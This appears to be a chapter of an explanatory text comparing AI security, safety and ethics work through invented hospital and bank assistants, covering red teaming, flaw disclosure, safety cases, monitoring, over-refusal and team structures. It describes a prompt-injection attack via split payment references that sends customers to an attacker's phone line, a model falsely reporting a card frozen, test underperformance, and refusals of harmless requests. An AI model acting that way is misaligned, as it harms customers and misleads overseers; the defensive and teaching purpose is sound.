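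Suppose three red teams test the hospital's triage assistant. The security team needs to find only one working attack, such as a planted letter that reliably jumps the queue. Qi and colleagues note that security researchers often dismiss a defence once a single attack gets past it.

The safety team looks for dangerous behaviour or abilities. It gives the assistant difficult but honest letters and counts how often the assistant is confidently wrong, because the harm depends on how common the mistake is. With a more capable model, the team may also want to know what the model could do without its safeguards, which is why OpenAI switched off its filters for the ExploitGym tests. One clear demonstration is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability.

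The ethics team looks for harm to particular groups. A single bad ranking is weak evidence of such harm, because the same mistake might happen to any patient. The team therefore needs a controlled experiment rather than one successful attack. It compares many matched letters that differ only in how they describe the patient, as in the emergency-care experiment with 32 versions of each case.

Developers often train models on the results of red teaming. Qi and colleagues describe how companies collect large sets of forbidden requests from red teams and train the model to refuse them. Red teams search for the worst case, but this training targets the average one. The model gets better at refusing requests like those in the collection, but an attacker can still try something else.

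Majumdar and colleagues think red teams focus too much on the model and too little on the people and institutions around it. They report that most testing is limited to English and that most employees who do it have little expertise in language, culture, history, law or ethics. They want red teaming to begin before development starts, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. A team that asked these questions about the hospital's triage software might have noticed that the cost of care was a poor measure of illness.

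The drawback of defining red teaming as challenging assumptions is that it becomes hard to tell apart from careful planning. A team given that task may not know when it has succeeded, unlike a team told to find a working attack.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* suggests joint red teaming as one way for safety and ethics researchers to work through their disagreements. The team would have to choose matched cases from the start, because a set of successful attacks can't be turned into a fair comparison between groups afterwards.

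### Reporting flaws

Computer security has an established procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the steps. Somebody who finds a weakness reports it privately to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks the report, decides how urgent it is and prepares a fix. They then tell the public, and the people who run the software install the fix. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if many vendors have the same weakness, a coordinator can step in, such as CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that produced the guide.

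Weaknesses are kept secret at first because announcing one without a remedy helps attackers more than it helps users. But somebody else may find the same weakness, and a secret is more likely to leak the longer it lasts and the more people know it. Disclosure therefore usually has a deadline. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre publishes 45 days after the first report whether or not a fix exists, though it may move the date, for example if attackers are already using the weakness. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range and recommends treating any such period as the start of a negotiation.

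This procedure suits the planted letter, because the finder can send the letter to the vendor, who can watch it jump the queue. It suits a biased ranking much less well. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why, using the example of a spam filter. Everybody expects the filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is almost useless, and even thousands of missed emails may not matter much, but a method for getting past the filter is worth reporting.

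A report of bias has to show a pattern over many cases, but a skewed sample can produce such a pattern even when the system is unbiased. The vendor has the full data, while the person complaining usually doesn't. According to Cattell and colleagues, a vendor may therefore dismiss a valid complaint with statistics that no outsider can check, and a misleading complaint may destroy trust in a system that works.

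They propose a parallel procedure for "flaws", which they define as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. Developers would state the intent and scope in a model card, a standard document that accompanies a model. The scope could later grow to include common uses developers hadn't foreseen, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

The difficulty is that the developer writes the first version of the card. Suppose the developer writes that the triage program ranks patients by the predicted cost of their care. The program then works as described, so it's unclear whether its low ranking of Black patients counts as a flaw, though an ethics team would want to report it.

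*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, which covers any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. A hospital surely has at least an implicit policy of treating equally sick patients equally, so the biased ranking would qualify. The proposal builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), citing it for the complaint that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable, and as a reason to accept reports of every kind of flaw.

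Developers, security bodies and public databases run systems for reporting AI flaws. In a comparison of 12 of these systems, the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. There was little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so somebody who discovers a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five forms.

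With FLARE-AI, the reporter fills in one form and doesn't have to decide first whether the flaw is a matter of safety or security. Early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine the later questions and suggest where the report should go. A yes to the third stops the process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter can send the report to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

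Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers use early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws. They leave it to future research to determine whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default.

OpenAI (2026) took a different approach in March by launching a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting abuse and safety risks, alongside its existing programme for security vulnerabilities. Staff can move reports between the two. Prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent belongs to the safety programme, although Lin and colleagues would call it a security problem. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. The safety programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private bounty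 programmes for particular dangers such as biological weapons.

OpenAI's announcement lists no category for bias. The company may reward other reports case by case if the flaw leads directly to harm and has a discrete remedy. That condition is easy to meet for a software error but hard for a biased ranking, where the remedy might be to collect new data and retrain the model.

### Threat models, safety cases and impact assessments

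Each field also has a characteristic document. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system affects and how. Some laws require one, but a hospital can also write one voluntarily. The table compares both documents with the threat model described earlier.

| Document | Question it answers | Evidence it uses | A finding about the hospital's assistant |
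|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What must the defenders protect, and from whom? | The system's design, known attacks, what attackers can reach | An outsider can send letters but can't alter the program |
| Safety case | Is the system acceptably safe for this use? | Tests, analysis of faults, records from use | Few urgent patients get a low ranking that nobody corrects |
| Impact assessment | Whom does the system affect, and can the hospital justify it? | Results for each group, patients' own accounts, the history of their care | Patients with few past records wait longer |

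A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones that people can check. In an invented example, an AI assistant ranks patients by urgency and places 5% of urgent patients too low. Nurses who review the queue catch 80% of those mistakes, so 1% of urgent patients remain ranked too low. A critic would look for the weakest step, which here is probably the nurses' review. If the nurses come to trust the assistant and catch only 40% of its mistakes, the figure rises to 3%.

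The other two documents can each undermine the 1% figure. A threat model may show that the figure holds only for honest letters, since somebody who plants text in a letter can cause a mistake at will. An impact assessment may show that the mistakes are concentrated. If all of them happen to a group that makes up a tenth of urgent patients, that group's rate is 10%. Somebody also has to decide that 1% is acceptable, and an impact assessment can address whether the patients had any say in that decision.

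The documents are useful only if people revise them. A safety case for the ExploitGym tests would have had to claim that the agents couldn't reach the internet. OpenAI staff saw evidence against that claim in late May, weeks before the break-in.

### Publishing details or withholding them

People need to know about a flaw that affects them before they can hold anyone to account for it, but announcing the flaw also informs attackers. Lin and colleagues list this among the tensions between safety and security, because openness that helps people find faults in a model and trust it may also reveal its weaknesses.

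Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for weaknesses, and tries to balance publishing what it finds with giving users time to protect themselves. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), it normally publishes after 90 days or once a patch exists, whichever comes first. If attackers are already exploiting a critical weakness, it aims for seven days. After a patch, it usually waits another 45 days before giving full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

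The number of findings makes these rules harder to follow. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 weaknesses to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the weaknesses, or about 12%. These are the company's own figures, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who can't fix weaknesses as fast as a model can find them. When a deadline passes without a patch, Anthropic must either publish information that may help attackers or depart from its usual timetable.

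About three weeks after Anthropic's public dashboard opened, the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being made public. The delay may have protected users, but it also showed why outsiders want a way to check what a company is holding back.

Anthropic partly addresses this problem with a list of hashes. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can find a second document that gives the same string. Anthropic publishes the hash of each finding first and the details later. Anyone can then hash the details and check whether they match, so Anthropic can't change a finding in the meantime without being detected. But nobody can tell from the list whether Anthropic left a finding off it. Anthropic also acknowledges that the dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the hashes.

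Secrecy about a flaw is harder to justify when the flaw is a biased ranking. An attacker has little to gain from learning that a hospital ranks Black patients too low, while patients who knew could ask a doctor to check their place in the queue. Cattell and colleagues point out that people in an affected group need to know about a flaw so that they can change how they use the system, but also think the vendor deserves a chance to correct it. A sensible compromise is to disclose early that a flaw exists and who is at risk, and to hold back only the instructions for exploiting it, which usually don't exist for bias.

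### Monitoring users or protecting their privacy

A company that reads its users' conversations can catch people who are planning attacks, but it will also read many private conversations that have nothing to do with attacks. Privacy is both an ethical and a security concern, because security includes protecting confidentiality. Qi and colleagues list users' conversations among the confidential information in an AI system, and add that the company providing the system may itself be the adversary, since it can see all the logs.

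Even a good monitor can flag many innocent people. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are preparing attacks. If the monitor catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, it flags about 1,000 innocent people, who make up roughly 92% of all the users it flags.

The usual way to limit the damage is to have software do the first screening, let staff read only what it flags, delete the rest quickly, and record who reads what. Each measure weakens security, quick deletion most of all, because some attacks are discovered late. OpenAI didn't discover the June break-in at Medicare until August, and presumably needed records from June to find it. A rule that deleted everything after 30 days would have left little to investigate. A company could apply such a rule to its customers' conversations but keep the records of its own agents' actions longer,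 since these usually contain less about anybody's private life.

### Refusing risky requests or serving legitimate users

Defenders are often the people who most need to ask AI models about attacks. For example, commercial models refused to analyse the records of the July break-in for Hugging Face's staff. That attack was already over, but models could also refuse to help someone trying to stop an attack in progress.

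A model can also refuse a harmless request by mistake. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built a test called *XSTest* with 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. That model is long out of date, and the requests were written to provoke mistakes, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use in 2026. A developer should still count wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score if only harmful answers were counted.

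Developers can reduce the conflict by asking what a refusal achieves. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce information people can easily find with a search engine. By the same reasoning, refusing to give such information annoys a lot of people while protecting hardly anyone. Refusals make more sense when an answer would really help someone do something dangerous.

For those requests, a company can check who is asking and give approved defenders fewer restrictions. That would have helped Hugging Face. It would do less for a student or an unpaid maintainer in a poor country who has no employer to vouch for them. It also requires the company to collect identity documents and gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts.

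### Defences that work less well for some groups

A defence can also make a system less accurate, and the loss may not be spread evenly. Lin and colleagues mention, without giving measurements, that aggressive adversarial training might reduce accuracy or fairness on ordinary inputs. Older work on image recognition does include measurements.

In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on inputs that an attacker has altered as harmfully as possible. The developer solves a version of the minimax problem described earlier, minimising the average of max L(θ, x + δ), where the attacker can add to a training image x any change δ too small for a person to notice. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported that a standard image classifier trained this way recognised 93% of cars but only 65% of cats in unaltered pictures, and 67% of cars but only 17% of cats under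 attack. The training data had equal numbers of both, and ordinary training hadn't produced a comparable gap.

This is probably because cats look more like the other animals in the data than cars look like anything else, so a smaller change can make a model mistake a cat for another animal. Models may similarly be worse at telling apart some people's faces, voices or medical records, perhaps because the training data includes fewer of them.

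Differential privacy, which protects the people whose records a model learns from, can have a similar effect. It requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far a single record can move the model at each training step, then adding random noise.

The limit affects unusual records most. Suppose, in another invented example, that a typical record pulls on the model with strength 1, while a record from a small group that the model handles badly pulls with strength 5. If the group makes up 10% of the records, it supplies about 36% of the total pull. A limit of 1 leaves typical records unchanged but cuts the group's share to 10%, so the model learns more slowly from the cases it gets wrong. Random noise makes this worse because it obscures a small group's signal before a larger group's.

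Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported this effect in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). In one experiment, a program that guessed gender from photographs was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and training it with differential privacy widened the gap.

Both results show that a defence can hurt some groups more than others, but they come from image classifiers that are several years old, so they don't show how large the effect is in a current language model. A developer can measure the effect by comparing accuracy for each group before and after adding the defence. If accuracy falls more for one group, more data from that group may close the gap. Otherwise the developer has to choose between a weaker defence and a less fair system.

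### Three reports on one filter

In this invented example, the hospital lets patients write to its assistant directly and installs a filter that blocks 95% of attacks. In one month, the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of 100,000 harmless requests in one dialect and 4% of 20,000 in another. If each request comes from a different patient, it blocks 1,000 people who use the first dialect and 800 who use the second, or 1.5% of the 120,000 patients who made harmless requests.

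The security team reports that the filter stops 95% of attacks, and the product team reports that it wrongly blocks 1.5% of requests. Both figures are correct, but a breakdown by dialect is needed to see that people who use the second dialect are four times as likely to be blocked.

The fourfold gap is invented, but such gaps exist. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that programs trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English.

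The security team would like a stricter filter, which might stop 98% of attacks but double the wrong blocks, to 2,000 people in the first dialect and 1,600 in the second. The product team would prefer a looser filter, which might halve the wrong blocks to 500 and 400 but stop only 90% of attacks. With either filter, the rate of wrong blocks would still be four times as high for the second dialect as for the first.

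The safety team would assume that some attacks will get through, and would try to limit the damage. It could require a nurse to confirm whenever the assistant moves a patient to the top of the queue. A planted instruction would then do less harm, but nurses would have more work and some real emergencies would wait for confirmation. The confirmation step also wouldn't help the patients whom the filter turns away.

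The ethics team would retrain the filter on more harmless messages in the second dialect. If that lowered the rate there to 1%, the filter would turn away 200 of those patients instead of 800, and the overall rate would fall to 1%. The hospital would have to pay for the retraining, and the security team might have to wait for its own improvements. Collecting and keeping patients' messages would also create a new privacy risk.

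Loosening the filter for the second dialect only would be quicker, but attackers could switch to that dialect. If the looser filter stops only 80% of attacks written in it, switching would raise an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 20% per attempt. The average success rate over all attacks would hardly change until attackers noticed.

Even to measure the gap, the hospital has to know which dialect each patient uses, and patients may not want it to guess that from their messages. It could instead test the filter on messages from volunteers, if it recruits enough of them. With 100 harmless messages in each dialect, the filter would block about one in the first and four in the second. If the two dialects had the same rate, five blocks would still split at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. With 1,000 messages in each, the expected numbers are 10 and 40, and a split that uneven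 would almost never happen by chance.

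## Who does each kind of work, and for whom?

Seven jobs cover most of the work in AI security, AI safety and AI ethics. Employers divide these jobs differently, and in a small organisation one person may do several. The table generalises from job advertisements. The last column is partly inference because employers rarely state who may stop a release.

| Job | Usual training | Daily task | Main document | Whom it mainly serves | Can it stop a release? |
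|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI security engineer | Cybersecurity, cloud or software engineering | Builds and checks defences around AI systems | Threat model, security review | The operator, and customers whose data it holds | Sometimes, if a release has to pass a security check |
| Red teamer | Penetration testing (authorised hacking) | Attacks the system before criminals do | Report of working attacks | The operator | No, but a serious finding can delay one |
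| Alignment or safety researcher | Machine learning | Runs experiments on why models misbehave and how to prevent it | Research paper or internal report | The developer and the public | Rarely |
| Model evaluator | Machine learning, or knowledge of a danger such as cyberattacks | Tests what a model can do and how often it fails | Evaluation report, often evidence for a safety case | The developer, governments and the public | Indirectly, if the company has set a limit in advance |
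| Responsible AI or ethics lead | Computer science, social science, law or philosophy | Helps product teams find and reduce unfair effects | Impact assessment | Customers and affected groups | Usually only by referring the case to a committee |
| Trust and safety specialist | Fraud prevention, investigations or content moderation | Finds and stops abuse by users | Usage rules, case records | Customers and the public | Rarely, but can suspend accounts afterwards |
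| AI governance professional | Law, privacy, compliance or audit | Works out which rules apply and checks that colleagues follow them | Register of AI systems, approval record | The operator and the regulator | Sometimes, by withholding approval |

### What employers ask for

Lloyds Banking Group's *AI Security Specialist* (2026) describes a typical security job at an ordinary employer, a British bank. The specialist assesses the bank's AI systems, commissions simulated attacks and uses the results to repair the systems. Applicants need about five years in cybersecurity. Lloyds Banking Group's *AI Security Engineering Lead* (2026), advertised on the same day, describes a job that involves more building. The lead writes the code and automation that protect the bank's machine-learning systems.

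Truist, an American bank, defines the job more broadly. Its *Principal AI Security Engineer* handles prompt injection and data leaks, but also unsafe outputs and "emergent agent behavior". Unsafe outputs can occur without an attacker, so this engineer also does safety work in the narrow sense. That seems reasonable for a bank, which has less reason than an AI developer to employ alignment researchers.

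The red teamer's job is even harder to assign to one field. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) requires experience in penetration testing and jailbreaking, and a public record, such as vulnerabilities the applicant has reported. The engineer imitates criminals who combine several weaknesses, and looks for payment fraud and coordinated manipulation of accounts. Anthropic lists the job under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", so someone with a security background works in a trust and safety department to make AI products safer. Trust and safety specialists also handle abuse that requires no hacking, such as one person opening a hundred accounts to get round a limit.

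For alignment research, engineering skill can matter more than a background in AI safety. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) is a job running machine-learning experiments. Anthropic asks for significant engineering or research experience but only some familiarity with safety research. Some of the experiments inform Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more capable models.

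Evaluators do similar work for different audiences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* posting, which closed in June 2026, is for a government team that studies, among other things, whether models perform worse on tests than they could. The institute shares its findings with developers, British and allied governments, and the public. At OpenAI, an evaluator's first audience is the company. Its *Data Scientist, Preparedness* role includes building safeguards and monitoring systems as well as "running evals". Its *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* role covers both deliberate misuse and loss of control, so OpenAI uses threat modeling, a method from security, to plan for a danger that needs no human attacker.

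Responsible AI jobs vary the most, so applicants can't judge them by title alone. Lloyds Banking Group's *Responsible AI Strategic Enablement Lead*, advertised until August 2026, requires a doctorate in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. The lead advises product teams, designs reusable controls, and helps refer difficult ethical cases to a committee. The bank's *Responsible AI Lead*, advertised until July 2026, instead manages engineers who build AI agents for its telephone and digital services. The description mentions guardrails and security, but not fairness or bias. The bank had used nearly the same text in a 2025 advertisement, also titled *Responsible AI Lead*, so the title probably wasn't a mistake.

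Safety jobs can also be hard to find by title. None of the jobs above has "AI safety" in its title, so a search for "AI safety engineer" could miss them all. Employers now advertise specialities such as evaluation, red teaming, preparedness, misuse prevention and compliance. A few advertisements aren't enough to measure how fast the general title is disappearing.

### Who can stop a release?

The Lloyds and Anthropic job advertisements for security, red teaming and responsible AI do not explicitly include the power to stop a release. One of the most influential jobs is OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, who must make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the role includes setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards or restrictions. Somebody else may still make the final decision on a launch.

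A job advertisement is weak evidence of authority, which usually depends on a company's internal rules. A junior engineer may have more power than the title suggests if the deployment software blocks anything that fails a security test. Truist's *AI Security Engineer* supports "deployment-readiness controls", which could work this way. An executive with full authority may also choose not to use it. When OpenAI's staff investigated the ExploitGym alarm in June, they advised that the run could continue.

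### How the jobs have changed since 2022

Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, studied 79 advertisements for responsible AI jobs from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They found seven kinds of role: technical researchers (24 advertisements), researchers in law, philosophy and social science (14), data scientists (10), engineers (8), managers (7), policy analysts (4) and directors (4). The other advertisements were for less common jobs, such as data ethicist.

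The advertisements for managers mostly asked for a technical degree, but most of the five managers interviewed had studied subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy and had taught themselves AI ethics. Many interviewees had created their own jobs or were the first to hold them, and some still had to explain to colleagues why ethics assessments were worth paying for.

In 2022 one job often covered both ethics and safety. Technical researchers worked on fairness, privacy and alignment, and engineers built tools to test for both bias and alignment. Only one advertisement was for a "safety specialist", who would test systems built on language models for failures. By 2026 several specialised jobs had developed around that task, including the evaluators, red teamers and threat modelers described above.

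Rismani and Moon searched for words such as "ethics", "fairness" and "responsible AI", so they would have missed most security jobs and many safety jobs. Their figures therefore can't show how much hiring has grown.

### Which skills are in demand?

The largest collection of recent job advertisements comes from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that recommends careers it thinks will do the most good. Its job board carried 3,654 AI safety and security postings between March 2023 and March 2026, each tagged with the main skills. Research was the most common tag (43%), followed by policy (24%), software engineering (21%) and information security (19%). Many jobs combined skills, most often research with policy (11%) or software engineering (10%).

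AI companies wanted a different mix of skills. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek most often wanted information security (49% of their 645 postings), ahead of software engineering (39%) and research (37%). These six companies accounted for 18% of all postings but 46% of those that needed information security, probably because they own some of the models most worth stealing. Universities mostly wanted researchers (86%), while non-profit organisations wanted outreach skills unusually often (21%). Among 349 leadership jobs, 52% called for management skills and only 9% for research.

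These figures cover jobs that 80,000 Hours chose to recommend, which may differ a lot from the whole job market. A bank's security department could hire dozens of people without appearing on the board. Many employers fill jobs without advertising, and some jobs may appear twice. The board has no tag for ethics, so the figures don't show how many postings involved it. A single employer can also distort the figures. The AI Security Institute placed 215 of the 386 government postings, and a third of its postings needed software engineering, compared with 12% of the other government postings.

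Advertisements also can't show why employers turn people down. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The main shortage they described was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Organisations with nobody to train beginners hire people who can already work alone, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. This must make it harder for outsiders to get in, however able they are. AI companies often assign engineers they already employ to build safety measures into products.

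The interviewees expected AI agents to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. If employers stop hiring juniors, the shortage of seniors will probably get worse. In policy jobs, the most common gap was experience of how government works. MATS Research chose the organisations itself and reports impressions without counts. It also runs a fellowship and seeks donations for it, which is a reason for caution about its conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into the field.

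The evidence for growth in AI security jobs is weaker than it looks. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* reports a finding by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that 74% of companies had reorganised their security teams because of AI tools. But a team that uses AI to sort alerts may do nothing to protect AI systems. SANS also counted thousands of British advertisements for AI security jobs on LinkedIn. Its examples include red teamers who test AI, but also deepfake detection specialists, who protect people from AI-generated fraud rather than protecting AI systems.

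People who already have another job do much of the work in AI governance. The IAPP, an association that began with privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in spring 2024 for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), produced with the company Credo AI. The survey found that 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance, and that 59% of privacy teams had taken on extra responsibility for it. Large companies can divide the work among several people, but small ones look for one person who understands AI, law and risk. The most common difficulty in reporting on AI governance was a lack of tangible measures, which 61% mentioned.

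More recent surveys suggest that the profession is becoming established, though its resources are uncertain. IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) was the first edition to cover the pay of AI governance professionals. IAPP's latest general governance survey, the *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025), drew more than 600 responses from its members, who probably take governance more seriously than most. ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. The two associations surveyed different people, but if both are right, many companies are giving AI governance to shrinking teams.

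### A bank's assistant from design to first incident

An imaginary bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions, reads their recent transactions, freezes lost cards and opens disputes over payments. It plans to buy the underlying language model from a developer.

The AI governance professional starts by entering the assistant in the bank's register, working out which rules apply and getting one executive to accept responsibility for it, and gives the product team a list of requirements. Without this work, the bank might learn only after a complaint that no one was in charge of the assistant, or that its contract let the developer keep customers' conversations.

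Next, the responsible AI lead asks whom the assistant could treat badly. The bank offers a payment plan to customers who have missed a loan payment, but under the draft instructions the assistant mentions the plan only when a customer asks for it. Customers who don't know about the plan will be told what they owe, but not that they could get help. An accuracy test would miss this problem because every answer is true. The lead records it in an impact assessment and passes it to the product team.

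Alignment researchers work for the developer and never meet the bank's customers. They have found that the model sometimes reports a task as finished when it has failed, and have made this rarer through training, so the bank receives a more reliable model. The developer warns about the remaining failures in its report, so the bank's evaluator simulates 1,000 requests to freeze a card. In four of them, the assistant says the card is frozen when it isn't, a fault the bank might otherwise have heard about from a customer whose stolen card still worked. The evaluator passes the result to the engineers, who arrange for the confirmation to come directly from the card system.

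The AI security engineer writes the threat model and works out who can get text to the bank's assistant. Anyone can, by sending a customer a penny with a message in the payment reference. The engineer makes sure the assistant can't send money, and gives the red teamer a list of the remaining weak points. Without the engineer, the bank might have checked only what customers type and overlooked messages in payments from strangers.

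The engineer had rated payment references a low risk because each is too short to hold a useful instruction. The red teamer sends four one-penny payments whose references form one instruction when the assistant reads them in order. The assistant then tells the customer to ring a "fraud line" that belongs to the attacker. The red teamer gives the engineer the exact steps, and the engineer stops the model from reading references. Without this test, the bank would have launched the assistant with a weakness it had wrongly dismissed.

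Before the release, the governance professional gives all the results to the responsible executive. One problem remains in the loan instructions, which the product manager wants to rewrite after the launch. The responsible AI lead can't forbid this, so they take it to the bank's ethics committee, which allows the launch for everyone except customers with missed payments.

Six weeks later, a trust and safety specialist notices that 60 accounts have opened almost identical disputes in one week. Fraudsters are using the assistant to write convincing refund claims. Because they use their own accounts and a feature that works as designed, they set off none of the security engineer's alarms. Each claim looks normal by itself, and without the specialist the bank would probably have kept paying.

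The specialist freezes the 60 accounts and asks for the dispute feature to be switched off. At many companies, it might be unclear who could approve that. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), based on more than 3,400 responses, reports uncertainty about how to respond to AI security incidents and who is accountable for harm. At this bank, the responsible executive approves it within an hour. The security engineer preserves the logs, the evaluator adds the fraud to the tests for the next release, and the governance professional checks whether the bank must tell its regulator.

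The responsible AI lead reviews the 60 frozen accounts and finds that five belong to honest customers. Their airline had gone bankrupt, and they had all copied the same refund letter from a travel forum. The lead has the bank unfreeze their accounts and creates a quick way for customers to appeal. Nobody else had a reason to look for those five, because freezing all the accounts had stopped the fraud.

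## Where do companies place these teams?

In a large company, the department that employs specialists in security, safety and responsible AI partly determines what they find out and whose plans they can stop. A company can put them all in one central team, give each field its own team under a different executive, or spread them through the groups that build models and products. Large companies often combine these arrangements.

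### What each arrangement does well and badly

A central team sees problems from the whole company. If a planted instruction works on one product, the team can check the others in the same week. It doesn't work for the managers whose launches it reviews, so it can object more freely, but it relies on those managers to tell it what they are building. Its head can also settle disputes between the three kinds of work, such as one over whether to publish a flaw. This saves time, but senior executives may never hear that the ethics staff disagreed.

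With separate teams, security might report to the chief information security officer, safety to the head of research, and responsible AI to the legal department. No single manager can suppress objections from all three. But a release may need three approvals, and each team may see only its own part of a problem. OpenAI made that kind of mistake in early July, when it fixed the security hole but not the models. Separate departments make such mistakes easier, though they may not have caused this one.

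Specialists who work on engineering teams hear about bad design choices early, when they are still easy to change. These specialists are also the least independent, because the manager whose launch they want to delay may decide their pay and promotion.

A central team can review a single launch faster, but specialists placed with individual products can finish sooner when many launches coincide. Suppose a company has six products and six specialists, and reviewing a product takes one specialist six weeks, or three if they already work on it. Specialists placed one to a product finish all six reviews in three weeks. If the work divides evenly, a central team of six finishes one review in a week but needs six weeks to finish all six.

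### Early evidence from responsible AI staff

Many people who did this work in 2019 did not belong to a team dedicated to it. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations late that year. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone instead of in a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. One said that when they raised algorithmic fairness, colleagues asked "Whose job is this?"

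Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, typically from the press or the law. Some interviewees used that pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if investigative journalists found out. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers looked for bias in models about to go into use. Some volunteers risked their careers, and many had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews.

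A few organisations had begun to review their systems before anything went wrong. Several teams often shared the work, and lawyers sometimes oversaw it. Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where participants recommended that people at several levels of a company should be able to veto a project.

The interviews show how little authority these people had, but not which arrangement works best. The study didn't compare how safe or fair the resulting products were, interviewees recommended one another, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States. The study is also seven years old, though Rismani and Moon's later interviews suggest some of the difficulties lasted into the early 2020s.

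### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, including cyberattacks, biological threats and greater autonomy. Aleksander Madry led it until mid-2024, when the company moved him to work on AI reasoning, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second such merger in less than two years. The news came out on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began,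 so the change wasn't a response to the attack.

Jackson Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's Head Of Safety Is Reportedly Leaving As Part Of Company Reorganization*, reported that OpenAI's reason for the reorganization was to give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. That is an advantage of working close to the people who build models. The drawback is that Glaese now answers for both research and safety, so when the two conflict, the first person to weigh them has a stake in finishing the model.

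In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in separate teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* added that OpenAI had described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public.

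OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement that ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) also carried. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

The two accounts differ on whether the senior staff who now share the work still form a team. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) originally repeated the newspaper's claim. In an update of 18 August, the outlet added OpenAI's denial, admitted that it should have asked for comment first, and noted that nobody disputes the division of the work among those staff. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle the disagreement, because three leaders with the same boss could run one team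 or three. According to Jackson Chen, the company still had a Head of Preparedness in July, but the August statement doesn't mention that job.

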